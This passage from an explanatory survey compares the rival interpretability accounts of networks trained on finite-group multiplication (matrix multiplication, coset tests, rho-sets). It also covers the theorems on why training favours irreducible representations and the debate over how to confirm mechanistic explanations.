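Wu and colleagues state that ordering the irreps by ρ-set size matches ordering them by frequency. ρ-set size explains the two most puzzling observations, the preference for the standard irrep and the appearance of five-dimensional ones. It also fits the absence of the six-dimensional irrep, whose complete circuit would need 400 neurons in a network with 128. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks often had exactly four sign neurons, the same number as in the table.

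The match between ρ-set size and how often networks learn an irrep is looser in the middle of the table. The first five-dimensional irrep has six vectors, only one more than the standard irrep, but networks learn it about as often as the two irreps with ten vectors.

The figure of 100 neurons for the twisted irrep also overstates the difference. The full circuit is partly redundant because the irrep's ρ-set contains the negative of every vector. It is enough to keep the 50 neurons whose first vector is one of the original five and whose second is any of the ten. The linear halves of the ReLUs still cancel because the five original vectors sum to zero, and each score is exactly half its value in the full circuit. The twisted irrep therefore needs twice as many neurons as the standard one, rather than four times as many.

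A shortage of neurons probably doesn't fully explain the preference for small ρ-sets. If it did, narrow networks should avoid large ρ-sets more strongly than wide ones. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with 32 to 256 hidden neurons on S₅ and saw no noticeable effect on which irreps the networks learned. The wider transformers also learned fewer irreps, though they should have learned more if a shortage of neurons were the cause. Circuits with fewer parts might form more easily during training, but we can't tell this from the frequencies alone.

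### Subgroups in S₅ and S₆

Stander and colleagues looked at the same question in terms of subgroups. All their S₅ and S₆ networks had only a few sign neurons and at least a few neurons for copies of Sₙ₋₁, the subgroups that leave one object in place. When a network relied mainly on one kind of subgroup, it was usually these copies of Sₙ₋₁.

Beyond that, the networks differed. Many used a mixture of subgroups, often with a long tail of subgroups that had only one or two neurons each. This is again weak universality, in the 2023 study's terms. The prominence of Sₙ₋₁ also agrees with the ρ-set explanation, because in S₅ each of its copies has fewer cosets than any other subgroup that can solve the task.

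Some of the S₆ networks' neurons responded to unusual copies of S₅ and A₅. S₆ contains six ordinary copies of S₅, each leaving one of the six objects in place, and six exceptional copies that leave no object in place. S₆ is the only symmetric group with an outer automorphism, a relabelling of its elements that preserves all products but doesn't come from renaming the objects. This relabelling exchanges the ordinary copies of S₅ with the exceptional ones and turns single swaps into products of three separate swaps.

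Nothing in the network's input distinguishes the exceptional subgroups from the ordinary ones, though the exceptional ones look much more complicated to a person. The input is 720 arbitrary labels, with no information about objects or swaps. Since the outer automorphism leaves the multiplication table unchanged apart from the labels, networks with random starting weights and random training pairs must learn both kinds of subgroup equally often on average. So if nearly every S₆ network has neurons for ordinary copies of S₅, nearly every one should have neurons for exceptional copies too.

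The same reasoning limits what we can learn about universality from the other groups. In C₁₁₃, multiplying every number by the same nonzero number modulo 113 preserves all sums. A suitable multiplier turns any of the 56 frequencies into any other, so no frequency can be easier to learn than the rest. Unless a network uses all 56, chance must decide which ones it learns. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. Similar relabellings turn the two-dimensional irreps of D₅₉ into one another, and do the same for those of D₆₁ and for the two three-dimensional irreps of A₅. In all these groups, strong universality fails because of the task's symmetry whenever a network uses only some of the interchangeable irreps.

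S₅ is different because all its relabellings come from renaming the five objects, which leaves each irrep the same up to a change of coordinates. Its irreps are not interchangeable, so if networks consistently learn one more often than the others, that reveals something about the networks or their training. The 50 runs on S₅ are therefore better evidence of which irreps networks tend to learn than the runs on cyclic and dihedral groups.

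### What counts as the same solution

Whether two networks have learned the same solution depends on which account we use to compare them. We count irreps under the first account, subgroups under the second, and ρ-sets under the third. Each ρ-set belongs to a particular irrep. The table applies these criteria to three pairs of S₅ networks.

| The two networks | Same irrep? | Same subgroup? | Same ρ-set? |
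|---|---|---|---|
| Both have neurons for the ten-element subgroup D₁₀, but in different five-dimensional irreps | no | yes | no |
| Both use the standard irrep, one with S₄ and the other with S₃ × S₂ | yes | no | no |
| Both use the standard irrep and the same five vectors, but with different vectors *a* | yes | yes | yes |

The first pair is the D₁₀ example that Stander and colleagues had cited as evidence against GCR. The second pair is the reverse case. The standard irrep has a ρ-set of five vectors with stabilizer S₄ and another of ten vectors with stabilizer S₃ × S₂, and GCR does not distinguish between them. Even the networks in the third pair can behave differently, because the vector *a* determines which wrong answers come closest to the correct one.

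Weak universality has a similar problem because it requires describing the family that all networks draw on. Chughtai and colleagues hoped that researchers could compile a "periodic table" of features, and the six non-trivial irreps of S₅ seemed to provide one for that group. Their 50 networks used five of the six. But the list of irreps leaves out the subgroups, the ρ-sets and how neurons work together. All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had irrep sparsity and coset concentration, but only about half of those trained on S₅ contained complete ρ-set circuits with a shared *a*. So the evidence for weak universality is strong for the properties of single neurons but considerably weaker for the circuits they form.

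### Irreps that require complex numbers

Unlike the symmetric groups, many groups have complex or quaternionic irreps. A complex irrep has a character that takes some non-real values. A quaternionic irrep has a real character, but no choice of coordinates makes all its matrices real. The average of χ(g²) over the group is 1 for real irreps, 0 for complex ones and −1 for quaternionic ones.

When Wu and colleagues fitted coefficient matrices to the neurons' weights, they found rank one for real irreps, two for complex ones and four for quaternionic ones. These ranks may look like three different solutions, but they are compatible with a single one. Consider a neuron in a cyclic group whose left input is cos(θ + φ), where θ is the angle that represents x and φ is a fixed phase. With R(θ) for the matrix of a rotation by θ, there are at least two ways to write this input:

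cos(θ + φ) = uᵀR(θ)v, with u = (1, 0) and v = (cos φ, sin φ)

cos(θ + φ) = tr(R(θ)A), with A = ½R(φ)

The first form uses one vector on each side, like the neurons for real irreps, so its coefficient matrix vuᵀ has rank one, while the matrix A in the second form has rank two. Both forms describe the same neuron because the four entries of a rotation matrix contain only two different functions, cos θ and sin θ, up to sign. The fit therefore has many solutions, and standard least-squares methods return the second form because it has the smallest entries.

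The same thing happens in every complex irrep. The smallest solution averages the rank-one matrix with a copy rotated by the imaginary unit. The result has rank two and two equal singular values (the numbers that measure a matrix's size in its main directions). In a quaternionic irrep, the smallest solution averages four such copies and has rank four. Wu and colleagues found equal singular values in the complex case, along with pairs of conjugate vectors. This supports their suspicion that the network uses the form bᵀρ(x)a with complex vectors and keeps the real part.

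The neurons may combine differently, however. For cyclic groups, Wu and colleagues describe a circuit from earlier work on modular addition that needs only one neuron per phase, instead of one for each pair of vectors. Let α, β and γ be the angles that represent x, y and z at one frequency. The neuron with phase φ has left input cos(α + φ), right input cos(β + φ) and output weight cos(γ + 2φ). Summing over all phases gives a score proportional to

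|cos((α − β)/2)| · cos(α + β − γ)

The first factor depends on the inputs, and the second is the GCR score, which is highest for the correct answer. As α and β approach opposite points of the circle, the first factor shrinks towards zero, so this frequency barely distinguishes the answers. Other frequencies place the same two numbers at different angles, so a network can compensate by using several of them. Because of the first factor, the circuit for a single frequency isn't bi-equivariant. The standard irrep of S₅, by contrast, can give the correct answer the same lead for every input pair.

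### Dihedral groups and beyond

The ρ-sets of dihedral groups are too large for complete ρ-set circuits, even though the groups' irreps are real. In D₅₉, the smallest ρ-set of any two-dimensional irrep consists of the polygon's 59 corners, so a complete circuit would need 59² = 3,481 neurons, one for each ordered pair of corners. The hidden-layer networks of Chughtai and colleagues had 128 neurons, enough for less than 4% of the pairs, yet their average test loss on D₅₉ was 0.000006. These networks must use either a small sample of the pairs or a different circuit.

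A sample could be enough because neighbouring corners of a 59-sided polygon point in nearly the same direction, so the neurons for neighbouring pairs would do almost the same thing. In S₅, the five vectors are far apart, so no neuron can easily replace another.

McCracken and colleagues found approximate cosets as well as exact ones in networks trained on dihedral groups, and the approximate ones are consistent with this picture. A neuron whose input varies slowly around the polygon takes similar values on a block of neighbouring rotations, even when that block isn't a coset of any subgroup. The finding extends the coset account to groups whose relevant irreps have few exact cosets.

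The 2026 study *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* makes the stronger claim that multilayer perceptrons and transformers all learn the same divide-and-conquer algorithm. The study groups neurons that behave alike into clusters and finds that each cluster corresponds to a Cayley graph, a diagram with one point per group element and lines that show the effect of multiplying by certain chosen elements. Each cluster determines which class of elements contains the answer.

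The number of clusters a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. That is plausible if each cluster rules out a fixed share of the remaining wrong answers, because doubling the group's size then adds a constant number of clusters.

This is consistent with the variation that Chughtai and colleagues found. Two networks can follow the same divide-and-conquer plan and still divide the problem differently, just as both can run GCR with different frequencies. The 2026 study also describes every cluster that networks can learn on this task, which is the kind of complete list that weak universality requires.

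*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that approximate cosets in networks trained on cyclic groups establish universality between cyclic and permutation groups, since Stander and colleagues had found exact cosets in networks trained on the latter. This argument assumes that the coset account of S₅ is correct, and two families of groups are limited evidence for a general claim. Researchers can test the claim on other groups.

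One such test used elementary p-groups, which combine several copies of addition modulo a prime p. McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, concluded that networks learn a multidimensional version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Like the ordinary theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers, this version divides one problem into several.

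Alternating groups are a harder test because, from A₅ onwards, they have no normal subgroups besides {e} and the whole group. According to a July 2026 conference talk listed on Mila's page for Sihui Wei, who also worked on the dihedral studies, networks trained on these groups learn Schreier coset graphs. These generalize Cayley graphs by using one point for each coset of a subgroup instead of one for each element. If the subgroup is normal, its cosets form a group and the graph is an ordinary Cayley graph. The distinction never arose for cyclic groups because all their subgroups are normal.

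The points of a Schreier coset graph match the vectors of a ρ-set, since both correspond to the cosets of a subgroup. In A₅, the icosahedron's 12 corners correspond to the cosets of a subgroup with five elements. The two lines of research may therefore have found the same structure in alternating groups, though they describe different parts of it. The ρ-set account specifies the weights of every neuron, but 78% of the A₅ networks did not fit it. A graph that fits all the networks would have to leave some details of the weights unspecified.

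## Why does training select irreducible representations?

The three accounts describe what the weights of trained networks contain. Other work uses the task and the training method to derive which features a network should learn. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved the first such result for non-abelian groups. Two papers from 2026 study the training process itself.

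A network doesn't need irreps to solve the task. Morwani and colleagues describe a lookup table with two neurons for every input pair (28,800 neurons for S₅) and weights spread evenly over the whole Fourier spectrum. A theory therefore has to explain why training produces networks that use irreps rather than such a table.

For products of two elements, all three papers study networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. They all assume that training uses the whole multiplication table, but their other assumptions differ.

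| | Morwani and colleagues | *Sequential Group Composition* | *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the theorem | the best possible network | the order in which a network learns irreps | the final state of each neuron |
| Loss | cross-entropy | squared error | cross-entropy |
| Starting weights | none assumed | random, with size tending to zero | random directions of fixed length, with small outputs |
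| Penalty on large weights | tends to zero | none | none |

### The quantity that favours irreps

A squaring neuron with left weights u, right weights v and output weights w adds w(z)·(u(x) + v(y))² to the logit of z. Of the terms in the expanded square, only 2u(x)v(y) combines the two inputs. If w averages to zero, the neuron's average contribution to the correct logits is twice

T = average of u(x) · v(y) · w(xy) over all pairs (x, y)

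This quantity appears in all three proofs, and the group Fourier transform splits it into one part per irrep. Let A, B and C be the coefficient matrices of a neuron's left, right and output weights for an irrep, as in the third account. For real irreps,

T = Σ_ρ ⟨BA, C⟩ / d_ρ²

Suppose that u, v and w each have an average square of 1, and that the irrep ρ accounts for a share ε of each. Then ρ contributes at most ε^{3/2}/√d_ρ to T. Because the exponent is greater than 1, dividing a neuron's weights between irreps lowers the maximum T it can reach. For example, a neuron that divides its weights equally between the two four-dimensional irreps of S₅ can reach at most 71% of the maximum T for one of them.

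Within a single irrep, T reaches the bound only if A and B have rank one, with A = abᵀ and B = caᵀ for some vectors a, b and c, and C is a positive multiple of BA. Wu and colleagues had found the same properties in the individual neurons of ReLU networks.

The factor 1/√d_ρ favours small irreps. In S₅ the highest possible T is 1 for the sign, 0.5 for the four-dimensional irreps, 0.45 for the five-dimensional ones and 0.41 for the six-dimensional one. If every neuron maximised T, they would all learn the sign, and the network could compute only whether the product is even or odd. The three papers differ on how networks come to learn other irreps.

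### The network with the largest margin

A network's margin is the smallest lead of the correct answer's score over a wrong answer's, across all input pairs. Multiplying all the weights by a constant greater than 1 raises a positive margin without changing any answer, so Morwani and colleagues compare networks with the same L₂,₃ norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. Doubling a squaring neuron's weights multiplies both its output and its cubed length by eight, so replacing one large neuron with smaller copies that give the same total output leaves the norm unchanged.

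Margins matter because of an earlier theorem about networks trained with a penalty on this norm. As the penalty tends to zero, the network with the lowest penalised loss approaches the maximum margin for its size. The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds this network.

The result for groups requires all irreps to be real and the hidden layer to have at least 2Σd_ρ³ neurons, where the sum runs over the non-trivial irreps. That is 1,190 neurons for S₅. It also requires Σd_ρ^{3/2}χ_ρ(g) to be negative for every g other than the identity, which is true of the symmetric groups up to S₅. The maximum margin is then

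γ* = 2 / (3√(3|G|) · Σ_ρ d_ρ^{5/2})

In every network that reaches the maximum margin, each active neuron uses a single non-trivial irrep, and every non-trivial irrep has at least one neuron. For S₅, this margin is about five times that of the lookup table with weights of the same total size. If the condition on the characters fails, the neurons of an optimal network still use one irrep each, but the network may use only some of the irreps.

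The proof is difficult because the highest wrong logit depends on all the neurons together. Morwani and colleagues replace this logit with a weighted average of the wrong logits, which splits into separate contributions from each neuron. If all wrong answers had equal weight, sign neurons would be best. But in S₅, the sign can't distinguish the correct answer from the 59 wrong answers with the same parity. Raising their share of the weight to 77% makes the best neurons of all six irreps equally good. The last step combines such neurons into a network in which all wrong logits are equal, so their weighted average equals the highest one.

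It follows from the proof that every optimal network for S₅ has the same logits, up to scale:

logit(z | x, y) = Σ_ρ d_ρ · χ_ρ(xyz⁻¹)

This equals 119 for the correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. It is the GCR formula with each irrep weighted by its dimension. The hidden layer also multiplies entries of ρ(x) and ρ(y), so the first account correctly describes the best squaring network. The ρ-set circuit, which uses a single shared vector a, does not describe this network.

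Stander and colleagues suspected that neurons for subgroups such as S₃ × S₂ use only one irrep because of the margin. The theorem supports this explanation and shows that it is correct for squaring neurons.

Morwani and colleagues tested the result by training a network with 2,000 squaring neurons on S₅ for 75,000 steps, with a weak penalty on the L₂,₃ norm. Its margin approached γ*, and each neuron concentrated on one irrep. Larger irreps had more neurons, as in the proof's construction. That construction uses 432 of its 1,190 neurons for the six-dimensional irrep and two for the sign irrep. By contrast, the ReLU networks of Chughtai and colleagues typically used two irreps, and none used the six-dimensional one.

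The ReLU alone probably doesn't explain why these networks used so few irreps. Morwani and colleagues also trained a network with 500 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 71, with an ordinary penalty on the sum of squared weights. A typical neuron had about 90% of its input weights' power at one frequency, compared with almost 100% for squaring neurons. But the neurons were spread almost evenly over all the frequencies, while the transformer Nanda and colleagues studied used only five of 56.

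### Learning one irrep after another

*Sequential Group Composition*, from February 2026, studies how networks learn to multiply k group elements. The dispute concerns the case k = 2. The activation is a polynomial of degree k. Each group element is encoded as a vector by permuting the entries of one fixed vector, and the network learns to output the vector for the product. The usual one-hot input, which has a separate unit for each element, is a special case.

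The analysis assumes that all weights start very close to zero. Neurons are then either dormant, with almost no effect on the output, or active. Each dormant neuron slowly turns toward the direction that best matches the error the active neurons leave. The neurons with the best match grow first and quickly remove that part of the error. The other dormant neurons then turn to match the remaining error, so the loss falls in steps.

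The theorem identifies the irrep that comes next. Let s_ρ be the largest singular value of the encoding vector's Fourier coefficient at ρ, and let C_ρ be 1 for real irreps and 2 for others. Among the irreps not yet learned, the next one has the largest value of

s_ρ^{k+1} / (C_ρ d_ρ)^{(k−1)/2}

The proof maximises the k-element version of T over the irreps that still contribute to the error. With the usual input, centred so that its entries sum to zero, s_ρ is 1 for every non-trivial irrep. For k = 2 and real irreps, the formula then reduces to 1/√d_ρ, so the network learns lower-dimensional irreps first.

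A second theorem describes how the active neurons fit their irrep. With the usual input and a real irrep, their combined output becomes a multiple of χ_ρ(xyz⁻¹), as in GCR. The proof assumes that the neurons become active together and stay within their irrep. When k = 2, it guarantees an exact fit with 12d³ neurons. For the standard irrep of S₅ that is 768 neurons, six times as many as a whole network had in the dispute. In experiments, neurons stayed within their irrep more closely when their initial weights were smaller.

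Other experiments tested the predicted order. In S₃, the value for the two-dimensional irrep is 0.71 times that for the sign irrep when k = 2, and 0.25 times when k = 5. Networks learned the sign irrep first, and the delay before they learned the two-dimensional one grew with k. The longer delay may not be due to k alone, because the size of the starting weights also rose, from 2×10⁻⁷ for k = 2 to 2×10⁻³ for k = 5.

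*Sequential Group Composition* presents the fixed order as a form of strong universality that was hard to detect in earlier experiments because the preference is weak for k = 2. This fits the observation that networks trained on S₅ consistently learned the sign first, but it doesn't explain why they then differed in which irreps they learned. The theorem also requires different irreps to have distinct values, but with the usual input, the two four-dimensional irreps of S₅ have the same value, as do the two five-dimensional ones.

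### Where a random start leads each neuron

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, from June 2026, covers every finite group, including those with complex and quaternionic irreps. It divides training into two stages. In the first, each neuron's left, right and output weights start as random vectors of length 1. Training changes only their directions, and a small fixed factor keeps the network's outputs close to zero. In the second, the directions stay fixed and the scale grows.

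When the logits are close to zero, the network gives all answers nearly the same probability, and the cross-entropy loss is almost linear in the logits. If the loss is made exactly linear, the neurons don't affect one another, and each one increases T with its lengths held fixed. The paper's main theorem, which supports the third account, is that each neuron almost surely ends up with one irrep, or one conjugate pair, and rank-one matrices.

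To prove this, the paper examines all the points where such a climb could stop:

- Some have a negative T, or have T = 0 with no non-trivial irrep left. A neuron can reach these only if its left, right and output weights start with exactly equal amounts of every irrep, which has probability zero.
- At others, the neuron has several irreps or a matrix of higher rank, or has T = 0 with some non-trivial irrep still present. These are saddle points, where a small change in the right direction raises T. A climb from a random start avoids them with probability one.
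- Only points with one irrep, or one conjugate pair, and rank-one matrices remain.

The linear version stays close to the real loss for any fixed time if the outputs start small enough, but the theorem concerns the limit of infinite time. There is also no proof that the resulting network multiplies correctly in a non-abelian group. The theorem about the second stage, in which the loss falls to zero, assumes that the correct answer already has the highest logit. The paper proves this assumption only for abelian groups in which no non-trivial irrep is its own conjugate. In an experiment on a non-abelian group with 21 elements, the network reached perfect accuracy, and its neurons had the predicted form.

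Which irrep a neuron learns depends on its initial weights. Smaller irreps allow a higher T, but in an experiment on S₄, more neurons learned the larger irreps. The paper attributes this to random initialization, which on average puts d²/|G| of a neuron's squared weights in an irrep of dimension d. In S₅, that is 0.8% for the sign irrep, 13% for the standard irrep and 30% for the six-dimensional one. If the same tendency holds in S₅, squaring neurons would most often learn the six-dimensional irrep, which none of the 50 ReLU networks learned.

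This seems to contradict the February result, in which the network learns small irreps first. The results probably differ because of how neurons grow. In the February setting, the few neurons that match a small irrep grow first and change the error that the others respond to. In the first stage of the June setting, no neuron can grow, so each one finishes turning towards whichever irrep its initial weights favour.

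### What the theorems explain about the ReLU networks

Only the June theorem states that the weights have rank one, but the 2023 proof implies it for optimal networks. The maximisers constructed in the February proof also have rank one. The three papers therefore give good reason to expect the properties that Wu and colleagues found in individual neurons.

The theorems don't explain coset concentration, which requires special vectors b as well as rank-one weights. These vectors don't give a higher T, because a rank-one neuron can reach the same T whatever the directions of a, b and c. They don't give a larger margin either. The optimal network of Morwani and colleagues can use any set of perpendicular axes for each irrep, and for most choices, only the sign neurons are constant on such cosets. The cosets in trained ReLU networks must therefore come from something the theorems leave out, most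 likely the ReLU. Measuring coset concentration in squaring networks trained on S₅ would test this.

For the same reason, the theorems don't yield small ρ-sets. Wu and colleagues claimed that the vectors of different neurons together form a small ρ-set. Every vector belongs to some ρ-set, but usually a large one, so *Sequential Group Composition* overstates the connection when it describes its rank-one construction as essentially equivalent to their main claim.

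T also does not explain the preference for the standard irrep of S₅ over its sign-twisted version. Multiplying u, v and w by the sign turns a standard neuron into a sign-twisted one but leaves T unchanged, because the signs of x, y and xy multiply to 1. A squaring neuron that follows T is therefore not biased toward either irrep, but the size of the smallest ρ-set does differ between them.

The theorems also do not explain why the ReLU networks used so few irreps. Several differences could be responsible. The networks in the dispute had 128 neurons, far fewer than the constructions for S₅ require. They were trained with cross-entropy, so once they had learned one faithful irrep, further irreps could reduce the loss only slightly. They also had an extra linear layer between the embedding tables and the neurons. Penalising the squared entries of two matrices that are multiplied together amounts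 to penalising the sum of the singular values of their product, which favours products of low rank. This could favour few irreps, and also a shared vector a, which reduces the rank of the standard part of an embedding from as much as 16 to 4, but both effects are only conjectured.

None of the three main theorems covers ReLU networks trained with a fixed amount of weight decay. Part of the margin argument might carry over, because doubling all of a ReLU neuron's weights multiplies its output by four. The sum of squared weights, which ordinary weight decay penalises, therefore plays the role that the L₂,₃ norm plays for squaring neurons. But the calculation of the best neuron relies on the squaring activation. *Sequential Group Composition* reports that ReLU networks learned frequencies in a similar order to polynomial networks, but it tests this only on cyclic groups.

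### Predicting the irreps from the starting weights

The result closest to a prediction applies to abelian groups in which no non-trivial irrep is its own conjugate. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that the irrep with the largest initial coefficient comes to dominate a neuron if both inputs share one embedding table, the input and output coefficients have equal sizes, and their phases already match. With independent random starts, every non-trivial irrep is equally likely to dominate, so a very wide network uses all of them equally. The paper leaves open how neurons are distributed over higher-dimensional irreps, and it doesn't cover training on only part of the multiplication table, where grokking occurs.

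In September 2026, *Math for AI safety* stated the general question as a formal open problem. A network with one hidden layer of fixed width starts from Gaussian weights and is trained to multiply in a finite group, using gradient flow on the cross-entropy loss with weight decay. The irreps that appear in the trained network's outputs form a random subset of the group's irreps. The problem is to find the probability of each subset as a function of the width and the weight decay strength.

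Symmetry partly answers this question for some groups. In C₁₁₃, it makes all 56 frequencies equally likely, but how many a network learns and in which combinations are still open questions. The six non-trivial irreps of S₅ aren't interchangeable. They form 64 subsets, and 62 of these can identify every product. The exceptions are the empty set and the sign alone. A solution would have to give a probability for each subset and explain why the standard irrep is more common than its twisted version. *Math for AI safety* identifies the data to explain as the irreps that Chughtai and colleagues recorded, but their 50 comparable runs on S₅ are too few to estimate 62 probabilities with any precision.

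## How firmly can an explanation of a small network be asserted?

All three accounts passed peer review, the first two at ICML in 2023 and 2024 and the third at ICLR in 2025. Chughtai and colleagues wrote that they could "completely characterize the family of circuits and features" that networks learn on this task. A year later, Stander and colleagues wrote that they had completely reverse-engineered the same kind of network, but described a different mechanism. Wu and colleagues, whose description is the most detailed of the three, claimed to understand only about half of the networks they examined.

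### Correlation, function and mechanism

Part of the disagreement arose because the researchers made claims of different strengths. A claim about correlation identifies the mathematical objects that the weights and activations resemble. A claim about function gives a formula for the network's outputs. A claim about mechanism explains how the neurons produce those outputs when all they can do here is add two numbers and replace negative sums with zero. A mechanism determines a function, but different mechanisms can compute the same function, and different functions can correlate with the same objects.

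All three teams found that the weights concentrate on particular irreps, which strongly supports the 2023 claim as a claim about correlation. The claim was also nearly right about function. Chughtai and colleagues found the right irreps and the right kind of formula, but missed the extra matrix that the ρ-set circuit inserts between ρ(x) and ρ(y). How much this matters depends on the network, since the characters explained much more of the logits in the main S₅ network than in three others.

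The evidence supported the claimed mechanism only for the sign irrep. For the standard irrep, it showed that the hidden layer contains the entries of ρ(xy) and that the network depends on them, but not how the neurons compute them. The only multiplication formula proposed would have needed more neurons than the main network had, which a reader could have noticed in 2023 without a new experiment. Yet the caption of the paper's first figure states without qualification that the network uses its ReLU activations to multiply the matrices.

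The same distinction applies to the other two accounts.

| Account | Correlation | Function | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | irreps, in every network examined | close to the logits in some networks, less so in others | worked out for the sign irrep only |
| Coset tests | cosets, in nearly all neurons | counts the cosets that z shares with xy | describes single neurons, but not their exact values or how they combine |
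| ρ-sets | irreps and cosets together | explicit formula for about half of the S₅ networks | explicit formula for the same networks |

A test can support a claim at one of these levels without supporting one at the next. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) recommend replacing part of a network with a handcrafted version and checking that the network still works. Two of the teams did this. Chughtai and colleagues replaced the hidden neurons with the exact entries of ρ(xy), which supplied the product already computed, so they tested only the later steps. Wu and colleagues replaced the weights but kept the ReLUs, so the network still had to perform the disputed step.

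### What should count as confirmation?

Stander and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly. Researchers who find a circuit in a large network know that its parts are causally connected, but they have usually only observed that the parts' activity correlates with a certain task on a certain set of inputs. More than one theory can fit such observations. Stander and colleagues had themselves started from an observation of this kind, that neurons concentrated on single irreps.

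The principle is sound, but those alterations had similar effects on networks that can't use the coset circuit, which shows that testing isn't enough by itself. A successful test favours a theory only to the extent that rival theories predict a different result, so researchers have to work out the rivals' predictions as carefully as those of their own theory.

Wu and colleagues regard interventions as stronger evidence against an explanation than for it, and a calculation with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose an explanation starts with a probability of 50%, and an intervention has a 99% chance of giving a particular result if the explanation is true and an 80% chance if a rival is true. Seeing that result raises the explanation's probability only to 55%, while not seeing it lowers the probability to 5%.

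They also object that interventions don't measure how simple an explanation is. A complete list of a network's weights would pass every intervention but explain nothing. They therefore ask that an explanation yield a compact proof, one that takes less work than trying every input. The list of weights fails this test because it saves no work.

Demanding a guarantee is also useful because the people who proposed the explanation can learn from failures, as Wu and colleagues did. However, the method relies on the task being small. The ρ-set verifier saves time on each input pair, but it still does some work for every pair. This is feasible for the 14,400 pairs in S₅, but not for a language model, whose possible inputs no one can list. A guarantee there would need a different kind of argument.

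### Was there a real conflict?

Another view is that the accounts are compatible and the conflict was overstated. The strongest support for this view is that, for neurons whose coefficient matrices have rank one, irrep sparsity and coset concentration together amount to the structure in the third account. Wu and colleagues softened their original claim of a unification, but they still wrote in the conclusion of the published version that their explanation "unifies previous attempts".

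Two explanations of a network can both be true if they have different goals or describe it at different levels of detail. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different computations or place the same computation in different parts of the network.

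By this standard, there was never a conflict about correlation, because a neuron's weights can have both properties. Logits that follow the characters are also compatible with neurons that test for cosets. But the first two accounts did conflict over whether the neurons multiply two matrices or compare two numbers, because they give different answers to the same question about the same layer.

Neither Chughtai nor Nanda appears to have published a direct reply to the criticism. The closest thing to one is the review by Sharkey and colleagues. Chughtai is a corresponding author of the review, and its other authors include Nanda and Stella Biderman, who also co-wrote the coset paper. The review cites the three accounts as an example of different approaches leading to different interpretations of the same phenomenon, and calls it regrettably common in the field to confuse hypotheses with conclusions.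 It also notes that its views are not necessarily those of each author, so it isn't a retraction.

The two sides of the dispute overlap. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for discussions throughout their project, and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of causing offence. Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, also helped develop the compact proofs that Wu and colleagues used. Chughtai co-wrote a 2024 paper arguing that common measures of how faithfully a circuit reproduces a model are not robust.

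Sharkey and colleagues propose that if two methods describe a component differently, the hypothesis is invalid. The dispute suggests a weaker rule, that the descriptions may each be incomplete. That was the case here, since irreps and cosets were both present in the weights, and it was more productive to look for structure that would account for both.

### When several explanations fit perfectly

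For at least some of the group networks, evidence eventually favoured one account over the others. Méloux and colleagues asked whether the standard tests in mechanistic interpretability guarantee that only one explanation will pass. They chose networks small enough that they could list all, or nearly all, of the candidate explanations.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute the XOR of two bits. An explanation had to identify the logic gates that the network uses and the neurons that implement them. They searched for explanations in two ways:

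- **Circuit first.** They tried every subset of the network's neurons and connections, removed everything else, and checked whether the remainder still computed XOR. This worked for 85 subsets. For each one, they listed the ways of interpreting its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. There were 535.8 interpretations per subset on average, or about 45,500 in total.
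- **Algorithm first.** They started from two logical formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent each formula's intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' values with those from a different input and checked that the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to neurons, even after leaving out matches that a more inclusive one already covered.

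As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method. No network had exactly one interpretation under the circuit-first method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match under the algorithm-first method. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed the test.

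These numbers overstate how much the explanations disagree, because two circuits that differ by one connection count as different explanations, and so does the same formula matched to different neurons. An explanation of XOR also has few cases to get right, since there are only four distinct inputs, apart from the random noise added to them. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A network for S₅ has to get 14,400 cases right with 120 possible answers, which may leave less room for rival explanations. Still, two different formulas both passed perfectly, however explanations are counted.

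The ablations of the S₅ networks are a similar case, since all three accounts are compatible with a network that works just as well with only ρ(xy) left in its hidden layer. But here researchers could also examine the weights, about which the accounts differ.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, it only has to help people predict or control the network. That standard can still distinguish between rival explanations once someone specifies what they want to predict. For example, GCR correctly predicts that removing the standard irrep will ruin the main S₅ network, but predicting which mistakes a network is closest to making requires the third account.

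Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in these experiments. If uniqueness does matter, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter requirements, such as accounting for every part of the network and giving a causal reason for leaving any part out. They also consider that uniqueness may be unattainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

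### Judging faithfulness and complexity together

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a formal criterion that uses simplicity without relying on it alone. They treat an explanation as a way of communicating what a network does in as few bits as possible:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

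The first term measures the explanation's complexity, and the second measures how unfaithful it is, because a poor explanation needs long corrections to match the network. Since researchers have complete access to the network, they can measure the two terms separately. Gauderis and colleagues therefore recommend first setting a limit on the error, then choosing the simplest explanation within it.

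They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness, following earlier work by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, who co-wrote the third account. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the network's internal activations. Gauderis and colleagues require a version of explanatory faithfulness in which one can reconstruct every component from its explanation to within a chosen error.

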